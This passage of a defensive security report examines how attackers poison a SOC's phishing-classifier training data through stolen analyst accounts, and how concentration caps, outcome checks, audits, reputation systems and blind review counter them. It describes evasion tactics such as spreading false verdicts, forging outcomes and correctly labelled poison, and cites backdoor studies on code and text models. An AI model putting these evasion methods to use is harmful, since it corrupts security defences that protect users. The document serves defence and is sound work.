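In February 2013, staff examined 22 randomly chosen groups that the program had caught and found that all of them involved deceit. Malicious browser extensions accounted for 13 and fake accounts for 5. In tests on artificial data, a single run of the program found nearly all the accounts in large planted attacks, but attacks of exactly the minimum size were hard to detect.

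A later system, SynchroTrap, compares accounts in pairs. It counts two actions as a match if they have the same target, or come from the same internet address, within a set time such as an hour. It then measures how much of the two accounts' combined activity matches, using Jaccard similarity, links pairs that score above a threshold, and reports the resulting groups. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes its use at Facebook and Instagram. In August 2013 it found 1,156 campaigns with over two million accounts. Security staff checked random samples and found that at least 99% of the accounts in them were malicious. Facebook's existing defences had missed at least 70% of the accounts SynchroTrap found in each type of activity they covered.

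That precision depended on group size. Cao and colleagues discarded groups of fewer than 200 accounts because almost every member of the larger groups was malicious. A company with 12 analysts will never have a group that large, so it can't expect similar precision.

The same comparison can still work if it is limited to one family at a time. Suppose four stolen accounts each give five "benign" verdicts on the thief's campaign within an hour, and all their other verdicts are on different events at different times. Over a month of 800 verdicts each, any two of these accounts have a similarity of 5/1,595, or 0.3%, but within the family their similarity is 100%. However, four honest analysts on the same night shift might judge the same campaign in the same hour and look just as similar. Login sessions are better evidence. If four accounts share one unfamiliar device, their owners should be phoned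 immediately.

Honest people can also make the same mistakes. Moore and Clayton identified 161 PhishTank users who were in disputed votes more often than not. These users voted on the same links nearly 90 times as often as chance would predict. Moore and Clayton thought collusion was possible, but considered it more likely that well-meaning users were misjudging the same websites.

An attacker can try to avoid detection by spreading his accounts' actions out over time. Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of accounts that could act on one target unnoticed if he does this. With hourly windows over a week, however, their formula allows more than 10^49 accounts, which is too many to be a practical limit. Their economic argument is more convincing. Spammers rent machines by the hour and sell likes with a delivery date, so spreading out the actions costs them money. Someone who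 wants to corrupt a company's next retraining may have four weeks and no customers waiting, so delay would matter much less to him.

### Agreement between copies

A large effective number of sources is reassuring only if the sources reached their verdicts independently. Antivirus vendors learned this from an experiment that one of them ran.

*On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes how the company made 20 harmless files and added a false detection for 10 of them to its own product. Kaspersky then uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many vendors' products. Ten days later, up to 14 other vendors also flagged the 10 files. A German computer magazine had earlier tried the same with one harmless file, and some months later more than 20 scanners detected it. Anyone counting detections would have been certain that these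 files were malware, although all the detections of a file might trace back to a single false one.

It is less clear how much of this was copying. Securelist concedes that aggressive heuristics probably caused some of the detections. It does not report how many scanners flagged the 10 files that were given no false detection, which would have shown how often scanners flagged such files anyway. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), from the rival vendor ESET, objected that several vendors had detected only one or two of the files, and that one had called them merely "suspicious". But in a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, a Kaspersky researcher and an ESET researcher agreed that false detections can spread from vendor to vendor.

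An attacker could exploit this. Krebs on Security (2015) reported that another Russian vendor, Dr.Web, had run similar experiments. It also cited a Reuters story in which anonymous former employees accused Kaspersky of trying to trick competitors' products into flagging good files. Kaspersky denied the accusation.

Sources can also share an origin without copying each other's results. *MalDICT* (2023), a set of malware collections, found 11 antivirus products in its data that used the BitDefender engine to some degree. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that assigns malware to families, counts related products as one vote when they give the same answer. If those 11 products and four unrelated ones all flag a file, they count as 5 votes instead of 15. This may undercount a little, because many of the 11 also have their own detection technology.

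Two sources should be merged only if they have a known connection, such as a shared engine, and not just because they often agree. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (2022), which examined scanners of web links, points out that scanners with independent methods may agree because they are right.

If five analysts look up a link in the same reputation service and repeat its answer, their verdicts amount to one independent opinion. An analyst who sees a colleague's verdict before giving her own may also follow it. PhishTank hides the running tally until a user has voted, to prevent early opinions from influencing later ones. A SOC could likewise hide earlier verdicts until an analyst has given her own, and record which outside services each analyst consulted.

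### Patient attackers and honest specialists

All these checks are weaker against an attacker who spreads out his verdicts. If an intruder who can log in as any user splits the 60 false verdicts evenly among the 12 accounts, the attacked family has an effective number of 11.4, more than random assignment would typically produce. If the cap counts "benign" and "malicious" verdicts separately, all 60 false verdicts would pass. The main sign left in the verdicts would be that five analysts appeared to contradict themselves about one campaign.

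The attacker can also spread false verdicts across families. He might rewrite the campaign in 12 versions that share little text and give five false verdicts on each, which again stays within a cap of five. If the versions still have the same features, the classifier will pool them, so grouping by features would catch this. If their features differ too, he has to run 12 small attacks, and some may succeed because nobody else has judged those messages.

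An attacker can also spread false verdicts over time. If the count restarts with each batch, one account can add five false verdicts every four weeks and reach 65 in a year, so the program has to count over the whole retraining set. But if the count were permanent, an honest analyst who had marked five of a supplier's emails benign could not update the classifier with verdicts on later ones. Letting old verdicts expire after some months is a reasonable compromise, though a patient attacker can wait that long.

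Honest work can also look like an attack. Suppose only one analyst reads Turkish, so she handles all the Turkish-language phishing. Every family she works on has an effective number of 1, and a cap of five would discard most of her verdicts. Giving the work to colleagues who don't read Turkish might make the labels worse. PhishTank's users, for example, sometimes misjudged foreign-language websites.

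In most cases, the company can tell normal concentrations of feedback from suspicious ones by comparing verdicts with its routing rules. For example, sixty verdicts on Turkish phishing would be normal for the analyst who receives those alerts, but suspicious from anyone else. This comparison fails if an attacker takes over the specialist's account, because the attacker's false verdicts would be as concentrated as her normal work.

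## How can incident outcomes and other analysts show that a verdict is wrong?

To catch an attacker who has taken over an analyst's account, the company needs evidence about the emails themselves, either from incident outcomes or from other analysts who judge the same messages.

### Which outcomes deserve the most trust?

An outcome is strong evidence against a verdict if it would rarely occur when the verdict is right. It is independent if the source of the verdict had no hand in producing it. For a "benign" verdict on an email, a reasonable ranking, with the best evidence at the top, is:

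| Outcome | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic confirmation | Investigators traced an intrusion to this email | The investigator may be the analyst who gave the verdict |
| Later compromise of the recipient's computer or account | Someone attacked the recipient at about this time | The intruder may have used another route |
| Sandbox result | The link or attachment did something harmful on an isolated test machine | Malware may stay inactive on a test machine |
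| Complaint from a customer or employee | Somebody thinks the email did harm | Anyone can complain, honestly or not |
| Silence | Almost nothing | Attacks that nobody notices are silent too |

The ranking of evidence depends on how independent it is of the verdict being checked. If the analyst who closed an alert also writes the forensic report, the report adds little to his verdict. If he marked an attachment benign because it did nothing in a sandbox, a second run in the same sandbox adds nothing.

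An incident can refute a "benign" verdict, but the absence of one hardly supports it. Suppose that 10% of the emails in some group of "benign" verdicts are really malicious. A malicious email has a 5% chance of causing an incident that investigators trace back to it, and investigators wrongly blame a harmless email 0.01% of the time. After a traced incident, the probability that the email was malicious is

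0.10 × 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.0001) = 98%.

If nothing happens, the probability is

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.9999) = 9.5%.

The incident raises the probability from 10% to 98%, while silence lowers it by half a percentage point. Waiting longer makes silence more informative only if the extra time helps investigators trace the attacks.

The absence of a later attack is even weaker evidence that a "malicious" verdict was correct. The mail system deletes the message, so no attack follows whether the analyst was right or wrong. Evidence against such a verdict usually comes from someone affected by the deletion, such as a supplier who phones to ask why nobody has answered.

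### What should happen when an outcome contradicts a verdict?

A program could simply reverse the label, but investigators sometimes blame the wrong email. Automatic reversal would also let an attacker change labels by staging outcomes, for instance by filing complaints about a competitor's invoices. A safer rule reopens the case and leaves the label alone until somebody has looked:

1. A program links the outcome to the event and marks the case as reopened.
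2. The program also reopens every event in the same family that has the same verdict. Verdicts in quarantine stay there, and released verdicts remain in force during the review. If the outcome is a forensic report, the company finishes the review before the next retraining.
3. An analyst who has given no verdict on the family examines the disputed email and several others, without seeing the earlier verdicts.
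4. If she disagrees with those verdicts, she enters new ones under her own name, and a reviewer decides whether to withdraw the old ones.
5. If most of the contradicted verdicts came from one source, the reviewer checks a sample of that source's other work.

Reopening the whole family of emails matters more than correcting the verdict on one. Suppose investigators at the twelve-analyst company trace a stolen password to one of the thief's 60 messages. If the company corrects only that verdict, 16 of the campaign's 75 labels are "malicious". In a decision tree where the campaign has its own leaf, its score rises from 20% to 21%. If the reviewers correct the whole family, the score rises to 100%.

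A complaint alone should probably send the case to the ordinary queue. Otherwise an attacker could keep the reviewers busy by complaining about hundreds of harmless emails.

Because one contradiction can expose the whole family, the company needs only one of the 60 false verdicts to go wrong for the thief. If outcomes contradict each verdict independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one contradiction among *k* verdicts is

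1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each false verdict independently has probability *p* of being contradicted, a thief who submits 60 of them has a 95% chance of at least one contradiction when *p* is 5%, and a 45% chance when *p* is 1%. If he needs only five false verdicts, because few colleagues have seen his campaign, the chance falls to 23% when *p* is 5% and about 5% when *p* is 1%.

Assuming independence probably overstates the chance of catching the thief, because the messages are near-copies of one email. At the other extreme, there is a 5% chance that someone investigates the campaign and finds all 60 messages, and otherwise nobody finds any. The chance of catching the thief is then 5%, even though each verdict still has a 5% chance of being contradicted. For a real campaign, the chance of catching the thief is probably between 5% and 95%, and it will be lower if the company counts only contradictions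 that arrive before it releases the verdicts.

### Why are outcomes missing where they matter most?

An analyst's verdict affects whether anyone will see the outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) studies this difficulty, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) illustrates it with bail. If a judge refuses to release a defendant, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. In a SOC, alerts that analysts escalate are investigated, but alerts they close as benign usually get no further attention. A false "benign" verdict therefore tends to prevent the investigation that would have exposed it.

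Suppose the twelve analysts close 4,800 events as benign in a month and 96 of them, or 2%, are malicious. If outcomes appear for only 1% of closed events, the company will learn of about one mistake. Dividing that one mistake by all 4,800 closed events would give an error rate of about 0.02%, one hundredth of the true rate.

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a partial solution called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. The most lenient judge releases the most people, so outcomes are known for the largest share of her cases. Evaluators start with the people she released and remove those with the highest risk scores from a model, until the share of her cases still released matches a stricter judge's release rate. They can then compare how often the model's releases and the stricter judge's releases turn out badly.

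In a SOC, the analyst who escalates the most would correspond to the lenient judge, because her alerts lead to the most investigations. The comparison is fair only if the SOC assigns alerts at random. It measures a model's or an analyst's overall quality, so it wouldn't identify the thief's 60 verdicts. It also provides no information about attacks whose alerts even this analyst closes.

The 2018 paper instead fills in missing outcomes where experts decide consistently. That might work with honest analysts, but it would be dangerous with feedback that an attacker can influence, because the verdicts are perfectly consistent in a family that only the attacker has judged.

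### What do random audits cost?

In a random audit, a program picks closed events at random for a second analyst to examine thoroughly. The choice doesn't depend on the verdict or who gave it, so the results are representative of all closed events. *REFINE*, for instance, checks a sample of the alerts that its language model closed without human review, and a single missed attack triggers a new round of learning.

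If the twelve-analyst company audits 5% of its 4,800 "benign" verdicts, it examines 240 events a month. Suppose the auditors find six mistakes. The estimated error rate is 2.5%, or 120 mistakes among all the closed events, although a sample this small is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1% to 5%. The chance of selecting at least one of the thief's verdicts follows from the earlier formula:

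| Share audited | Events per month | Chance of selecting one of 60 false verdicts | Chance of selecting one of 5 | Hours, at one hour per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48 | 45% | 5% | 48 |
| 5% | 240 | 95% | 23% | 240 |
| 10% | 480 | 99.8% | 41% | 480 |

At the analysts' normal pace of 12 minutes per alert, 240 audits would take only 48 hours, but most of the contradictions found by such quick audits would be false. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for programs that investigate security incidents, reports that experienced analysts under time pressure typically recognise 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. It attributes these figures to operational data that it does not identify. Auditors with the same accuracy would wrongly call 47 to 71 of the harmless emails in the sample malicious, while the sample would contain only about three of the thief's emails.

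An hour per audit should allow a much better examination, but 240 hours is an eighth of the team's working time. The company could save some of that time by grouping "benign" verdicts by source and email family, then auditing one email from each group. The thief's 60 verdicts form one such group, so one careful audit would probably expose them. The company should still audit some events chosen at random, since an attacker who knows the rule can send messages that belong to no family.

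Random audits are much less useful for finding rare attacks. Ndichu and colleagues cite a large SOC where only 0.01% of alerts traced back to true attacks. Auditors there would need to examine about 30,000 random alerts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack, which would take 6,000 hours at 12 minutes per alert.

The random audit should also include mail that raised no alert, because auditing only closed alerts would miss everything a poisoned classifier lets through.

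### How often do analysts agree?

Audits and reopened cases both rely on a second opinion, and analysts often disagree even when nobody is lying. Ghifiardi and Rachman asked four analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications company to review past alerts without seeing the earlier verdicts or any model's scores. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e),

where *p*_o is the share of alerts on which two analysts agree and *p*_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

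Three analysts reviewed the same 2,000 alerts, chosen at random from those that two triage models had not ranked highly. Their average kappa was −0.021. They escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of the alerts. If the analysts who escalated 62% and 17% decided independently, and every alert were either escalated or dismissed, they would agree on 0.62 × 0.17 + 0.38 × 0.83, or 42%, of the alerts. A rule that reopened a case whenever they disagreed would then reopen more than half of the cases.

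Analysts agreed more closely on alerts that a model had selected as likely threats. One pair reached a kappa of 0.588 on one such selection, and another pair reached 0.422 on a different one. On the first selection, every alert that either analyst escalated was a threat according to the earlier verdicts, but one analyst escalated only 16% of the threats and the other only 35%. Two analysts can therefore agree fairly well and still miss most threats.

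These figures probably exaggerate how much analysts disagree in normal work. Each session lasted about 45 minutes and covered up to 3,027 alerts, which leaves less than a second per alert. The analysts must have decided at a glance or marked alerts in groups. The study also had only four participants and treated earlier analysts' verdicts as correct.

Shared mistakes are a bigger problem than disagreement because a second opinion can't reveal them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared five ways of using a language model to triage alerts. All five missed 26 of the 225 attacks, and all five caught only 32. Unanimous dismissal was still some evidence that an alert was harmless, since 2.9% of the 905 alerts that all five dismissed were attacks, compared with 18% of all alerts in the test. But a SOC that asked a person to review alerts only when the approaches disagreed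 would have missed those 26 attacks, about one in nine.

*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) calls this problem "correlated agreement blindness". Its triage system therefore uses both disagreement between its two models and a separate risk score to decide which alerts an operator should review.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* also found that four of the five approaches gathered less evidence before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. One approach averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. If human analysts do the same, reviewers should be most suspicious of "benign" verdicts with no recorded evidence.

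### Can agreement reveal who is reliable?

The Dawid–Skene method, which two statisticians published in 1979, estimates each person's reliability without knowing any of the right answers. It needs several verdicts on the same events. For each analyst it estimates two rates: the chance that she marks a malicious event malicious, and the chance that she marks a benign event benign. The calculation has four steps:

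1. Guess the truth about every event, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each analyst's two rates, together with the overall share π of malicious events.
3. Use these numbers to calculate the probability that each event is malicious.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

The formula in step 3 is

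P(malicious) = π · *M* / (π · *M* + (1 − π) · *B*).

*M* is the probability that the analysts would give these verdicts if the event is malicious, and *B* is the probability that they would give them if it is benign. The method assumes that the analysts' verdicts are independent given the event's true class, so *M* and *B* are each a product with one factor per analyst.

Suppose three analysts each recognise 85% of malicious events and 75% of benign ones. Two call an email malicious and the third calls it benign. Then

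*M* = 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.108

*B* = 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.047.

The probability that this event is malicious is 70% if half of all events are malicious, but 2.3% if only 1% are. A majority vote would give the same answer in both cases.

The method can also give a reliable analyst more weight. If the third analyst is right 98% of the time on both kinds of event, the probability that the event is malicious falls from 70% to 19%, and her one "benign" verdict outweighs two "malicious" ones. This helps when she is honest, but it also makes her account more useful to an attacker who takes it over.

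In the twelve-analyst example, each of the campaign's 75 messages has only one verdict, so the method can't compare verdicts on the same message. The company could instead treat the campaign as a single event and give each source one vote. If half of all events are malicious and the original rates apply, five "malicious" votes and one "benign" vote give a 99% probability that the campaign is malicious.

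A source that is always wrong does little harm, because the method learns to reverse that source's verdicts. A thief who lies about one campaign and tells the truth about everything else is harder to handle. Suppose second readers have judged every event in his queue and 400 are malicious, including 60 from that campaign. If he is honest about the other 340 and recognises 85% of them, his estimated detection rate is 72%, well within the range of honest analysts in Ghifiardi and Rachman's study.

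Copied verdicts break the assumption that analysts judge independently. If half of all events are malicious, one "benign" verdict from an ordinary analyst lowers the probability that an email is malicious from 50% to 17%. If three colleagues repeat her verdict, the method treats the four verdicts as separate evidence and lowers the probability to 0.16%. The company should therefore merge duplicated sources before it runs the calculation.

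Collusion can reverse the result. Suppose five accounts judge the same events and an attacker controls three of them, which always agree. The majority vote in step 1 then always matches the attacker's labels. Step 2 rates the attacker's accounts as 100% accurate and counts any disagreement by the two honest analysts as a mistake. Step 3 returns the attacker's labels with complete certainty, and repeating the steps changes nothing. Including events whose truth the company has established through audits would help only if the attacker lies about some of them.

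### Can a source earn influence from outcomes?

In *The influence limiter*, Resnick and Sami (2007) proposed a method that rewards sources for improving predictions instead of agreeing with each other. They designed it for websites that recommend products, where a seller might open many accounts to praise his own goods. Each source starts with almost no influence and gains more when its ratings bring the site's prediction closer to what a user later says.

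For security verdicts, a program would keep a prediction *q*, the probability that an event is malicious, and a reputation *R* for each source. A source with the forecast *f* moves the prediction part of the way:

*q* ← *q* + β · (*f* − *q*), where β is *R* or 1, whichever is smaller.

When an outcome *y* arrives (1 for malicious, 0 for benign), the program compares the source's forecast with the prediction *q* that stood before it:

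*R* ← *R* + β · [(*q* − *y*)² − (*f* − *y*)²].

Suppose a new analyst starts with a reputation of 0.01. The existing prediction that an email is malicious is 0.5, she forecasts 0.9, and the email turns out to be malicious. Her forecast moves the prediction only to 0.504, but her reputation grows by 24%, to 0.0124. If she had been wrong, her reputation would have fallen by 56%. If the prediction always starts at 0.5, she needs 22 correct forecasts in a row to reach full influence, or about 41 outcomes if she is right 90% of the time. She can't build a reputation by copying the existing prediction, because a forecast equal to it leaves her reputation unchanged.

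Under the theorem, if each account starts with a reputation of *c*/*n*, an attacker with at most *n* fake accounts can't increase the total prediction error by more than *c*, however many honest sources there are. With 12 accounts that each start at 0.01, the limit is 0.12. Resnick and Sami's later summary of their work, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, notes that this covers only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction for that item. A false verdict does most of its harm through a retrained classifier's errors on later emails. A company could use β as a weight in training, but the theorem wouldn't limit those errors.

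The drawback is that the system ignores useful information from honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami prove that the loss per honest source grows at most in proportion to log(*n*/*c*). In the example, a starting reputation of 0.0001 would require 43 correct forecasts in a row instead of 22, so a starting reputation a hundred times smaller only doubles the wait. They also prove that any equally robust system must lose about as much in the worst case, because it can't distinguish an informed newcomer from a lucky guesser until many outcomes have arrived. No useful system can therefore withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts. This matters less in a SOC, where accounts are scarce and the company can tolerate a higher starting reputation.

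The wait depends on how often verdicts receive an outcome. If 5% do, an analyst who needs 41 outcomes must give about 820 verdicts, which takes roughly a month in the twelve-analyst company. If only 1% do, she needs about five months. Her verdicts will hardly count during that time, even if she is the first to recognise a new campaign.

Selective labels create another difficulty, since a source loses no reputation for a false "benign" verdict that nobody checks. Kutty and Sami, in *A Prediction Market Approach to Learning with Sequential Advice*, adapted the method to a website whose users never look at articles with low predicted ratings. Their algorithm performs random audits by raising the ratings of a small random share ε of items so that users inspect them. Sources gain full influence only at a reputation of 1/ε, which is 20 for an audit rate of 5%, so honest newcomers wait even longer.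 The analysis also assumes that each honest source combines all earlier honest forecasts perfectly, which Kutty and Sami concede is a strong assumption.

### Patient attackers and forged outcomes

A patient attacker can earn a reputation through honest work and then use it to submit false verdicts. In the example with a starting prediction of 0.5, an analyst with full influence who is right 90% of the time gains an average of 0.16 per outcome and loses 0.56 for each false verdict that an outcome exposes. About 210 outcomes would therefore give the analyst enough reputation to submit 60 false verdicts at full weight, even if the company discovered each one immediately. With outcomes for 5% of verdicts, an honest analyst takes about six months to build that much reputation, including the time to reach full influence, but someone who steals the account gets it immediately.

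This doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits net damage to the amount of error the account previously removed, plus its starting reputation. But the thief can concentrate his errors on the one campaign he cares about, while the analyst's good work was spread over hundreds of ordinary emails.

Capping reputation would help. With a maximum of 2, the thief would lose full influence after two exposed lies. Honest analysts would lose little, since influence can't exceed 1 anyway, but they would have less protection after a run of mistakes.

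The cap fails if the thief gives all 60 verdicts before the first outcome arrives. To prevent this, the program would have to set aside some reputation for every verdict still awaiting an outcome, and an honest analyst with 40 new verdicts a day would soon run out. Setting reputation aside once per family would be more practical, though an attacker could respond by spreading false verdicts over several families.

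Forged outcomes defeat the method more completely. Suppose the thief can also use the stolen account to write incident reports, and he records each of his 60 phishing emails as harmless. Each false verdict then raises his reputation by 0.24 instead of lowering it by 0.56, so he gains 14.4 in total when he should have lost 33.6. An honest analyst who correctly called one of those emails malicious would lose reputation. The theorem still limits the error measured against the recorded outcomes, which are now false.

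The company should not let an outcome raise a source's reputation, or settle a dispute about its verdicts, if the source's own account wrote or approved that outcome. This rule is enough against an attacker who has stolen one account, but an intruder who can log in as any user could write the verdict from one account and the outcome from another. The company needs outcomes from outside its own login system to guard against that intruder. Examples include a bank's record of a fraudulent payment, or a supplier's answer when the company calls a phone number it already had.

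## Who should release feedback, and how long should it wait?

Outcomes and second opinions help show whether a verdict is correct, but someone still has to decide whether and when it can be used to train a model. An attacker whose false verdicts have reached quarantine needs that person to release them or be too busy to review them.

### Someone other than the source

The basic rule is that nobody releases their own verdicts into the retraining set. Accountants call this separation of duties and use it so that no employee can both request and approve a payment. In a SOC, it prevents an attacker with one stolen account from both labeling a phishing email benign and releasing that verdict for retraining.

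A thief with two stolen accounts can use one to approve feedback from the other, especially if reviewers choose what to review. The twelve-analyst company could instead have a program pick the reviewer at random from the other 11 analysts. The thief would then have a 1 in 11 chance of reviewing his own campaign. If he splits the campaign into 12 families that look unrelated, the chance that at least one reaches his second account is 1 − (10/11)^12, or 68%. The company could require two reviewers whenever all the "benign" verdicts in a family come from one source, so that he would need three accounts.

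Reviewers should sign releases with a key that the ordinary login system can't unlock or reset, so that an intruder who controls that system can't approve his own verdicts. The engineer who trains the model is a poor choice of reviewer, because every verdict she holds back delays her own work.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Examining all 9,600 verdicts again at 12 minutes each would take 1,920 hours, which is the whole team's working time for the month. Reviewers therefore have to decide about families and look at only a few emails from each. For the attacked family and an ordinary one, the reviewer's screen might show this:

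| Information | Attacked family | Ordinary family |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 60 benign, 15 malicious | 40 benign |
| Sources | One account for "benign", five for "malicious" | Seven accounts |
| History of the main source | 60 verdicts on one family, usually at most 6 | Nothing unusual |
| Conflicts | Five colleagues disagree, no outcome yet | None |
| Score of similar emails without the main source's verdicts | 1.00 | 0.06 |
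| Score with them | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The last two rows show the expected effect on the model. To get them, a program trains one candidate with a source's verdicts on the family and one without, then scores the same emails with both. This takes minutes for a small set of decision trees, so the company can do it for every family that the earlier checks flag. In the attacked family, one account's verdicts would stop all alerts about these emails at a threshold of 0.5, and a reviewer can see this without knowing machine learning.

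The comparison works less well for correctly labelled poison. If an attacker has sent harmless newsletters with the same layout as the phishing emails planned for next month, releasing the verdicts lowers the newsletters' scores, as it should, but the program can't score the phishing emails because they don't exist yet.

### Judging before looking

A reviewer who sees "benign, known supplier" next to an email may stop checking once she finds signs of that supplier. Suppose she would recognise 85% of false "benign" verdicts on her own, but follows the verdict on the screen in 40% of cases. She would then catch only 51% of them. She would also agree with the source of the verdicts more often, which makes the review look more reliable even though it misses more errors.

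As with reopened cases, the reviewer should therefore first examine the emails without seeing the verdicts, the sources' names or the model's scores, and record her own judgement. The program then shows her the withheld information, and she decides whether to release the feedback. She can still guess that something is wrong if she receives only suspicious families, so the queue should include some ordinary ones.

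The security company Expel describes a similar sequence in *Precision and expertise* (McLaughlin, 2025). Its analysts hold a labelling session before every retraining of a model that picks out harmless marketing emails among phishing alerts. Each analyst labels the alerts individually, then the group discusses edge cases and trends and agrees on labels for the difficult alerts. Data scientists and security staff also review the model's performance together every quarter.

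Expel says that the share of harmless marketing emails the model recognises has risen from 13.3% to 26.4% since the company introduced the process in September 2024. It had no comparison group, and McLaughlin does not say how often the model mistakes phishing for marketing. Expel presents the sessions as a way to improve labels and doesn't claim that they stop attackers. A malicious insider could join a session and argue for his own label, so a company that copies the practice should keep a record of the label each participant gave before the discussion.

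### How many emails should a reviewer examine?

The retraining set has 9,600 verdicts, of which 60 are false. By the same formula as for random audits, a random sample of 100 has a 47% chance of including at least one false verdict, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 470. A random sample of just five emails from the attacked family is much more likely to include one. Only 15 of the family's 75 messages have true verdicts, so the chance that all five do is about 1 in 5,700.

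Having a false verdict in the sample is not enough, because the reviewer also has to recognise it. The last three columns show the chance that she recognises at least one:

| Sample | Hours at 12 minutes each | If she recognises all | If she recognises 85% | If she recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 20 | 47% | 41% | 27% |
| 470 at random | 94 | 95% | 92% | 77% |
| 5 from the attacked family | 1 | 99.98% | 99.7% | 92% |

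The five emails in the bottom row are near-copies, so a disguise that fools her once will probably fool her five times, and the 92% may really be closer to 50%.

The company also doesn't know in advance which family is under attack. If the month's verdicts form 400 families, reviewing five emails from each would take 400 hours. If the checks for concentration and conflict narrow the list to 40 families, the review would take 40 hours, but the reviewer would miss any attack that those checks didn't catch. She should therefore spend some of her time on families that no check has flagged.

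### Do people recognise poisoned data?

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct evidence in *META-SIFT*. They tested whether people could find poisoned examples in a training set. They built 16 sets of 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. They poisoned 10% of the images in each set, using a different attack for each set. They recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies and assigned three to each set, with each person inspecting only one set. The participants saw each image with its label and had to say whether the image was clean and matched the label.

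| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Poisoned images that people missed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 1 | 8.33% |
| The image and the label | 10 | 10.8% on average |
| Only the image | 5 | Over 86% on average |

People removed 91.67% of the images with false labels and also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. When the attacker had changed only the image, people did little better than chance, since flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss 90% of the poison.

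The results suggest that reviewers can catch label flipping but not correctly labelled poison. False alarms are also a bigger problem than they seem. A reviewer with the same error rates who checked all 9,600 verdicts would flag 55 of the 60 false ones and about 870 honest ones, so only about one flag in 17 would be right.

These percentages may not carry over to security data. Zeng and colleagues note that they used only one set of images, and the figure for false labels comes from a single attack, which three people inspected. Almost anyone can see that a picture of a ship is not a frog, while a good phishing email looks just like a real invoice. But a security analyst can look up a domain or phone the supplier, whereas the participants had only the picture and its label.

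Later evidence is thin. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), three experienced programmers easily told crudely poisoned code from normal code, but had more trouble with subtler poison. In *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), six doctoral students tried to find one poisoned sentence among 100 without seeing the labels, and two succeeded. The researchers draw no conclusions from the pilot because it was so small.

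Even a few poisoned examples that reviewers miss can matter if the company uses reviewed examples as a clean reference for an automatic detector. In one test by Zeng and colleagues, a detector with 100 clean reference images found 99.95% of the poisoned images, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned.

A reviewer's first finds can also make the rest of the search much easier. *SAGE* (2026) describes a program that uses a few confirmed poisoned images to find similar ones. Against three attacks on CIFAR-10, two confirmed examples were enough to find most of the 500 poisoned images if the program also had an equal number of clean examples from each class. When the clean examples were chosen without regard to class, it needed about five. Even with balanced clean examples, it removed roughly 180 to 220 clean images by mistake. On a harder set of photographs, it found only about half the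 poison in one attack. In the twelve-analyst company, most of the false verdicts are already grouped by family, so such a search would be most useful for finding related families.

### How long should a verdict wait?

A longer quarantine gives outcomes more time to arrive, but the classifier meanwhile trains on older events. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, measured part of this cost with 1.1 million programs that people had submitted to VirusTotal between 2012 and 2014. They retrained a malware classifier every week and varied how long it took for the correct label of each program to arrive. They also cite a report by the security company Damballa on how quickly antivirus products detect new malware. The table combines the two:

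| Time since the program appeared | Malware that antivirus products detect by then | Classifier's detection rate if correct labels arrive then |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92% |
| One day | 66% | – |
| One week | 72% | 84% |
| About four weeks | 93% | 80% |
| Labels never arrive | – | 76% |

The detection rates are for a false positive rate of 1%. Waiting four weeks instead of one lets antivirus products recognise another 21% of the malware, but lowers the classifier's detection rate by four percentage points. The two columns come from different data, so the apparent advantage of waiting longer is uncertain. The programs also stayed in the training set with provisional antivirus labels during the wait, whereas a quarantine would leave them out.

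How much a delay harms a classifier depends heavily on its design. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) tested a malware classifier that learned continuously from each label and had a drift detector, a program that notices when the data have changed. Delaying the labels by one day halved the classifier's precision. The drift detector helped when there was no delay but made the classifier worse when there was one. Delay may also harm systems that retrain only when they detect drift, like the one in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026). If the latest labels are still in quarantine when such a system detects drift, it may retrain on outdated data.

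### How quickly do classifiers go out of date?

Malware classifiers quickly get worse without retraining. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained on a single month of Windows programs with one retrained every month. On data from 2017 and 2018, at a false positive rate of 1%, the model trained once caught 56.6% of the malware on average, and the retrained model caught 86.7%. Part of the gap may come from the data, which combined two collections that had sampled programs differently. On Android apps, the same type of model caught 71.9% without retraining and 83.1% when retrained every quarter.

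The losses are larger over several years. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on Android apps from 2013 and 2014. Their best model missed 1.7% of malware from the same period, 51% from 2016–17 and 64% from 2018–25, though results varied widely from year to year. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline whether the classifier used an app's code, its behaviour when running or the structure of its function calls, so choosing different features does not avoid the problem.

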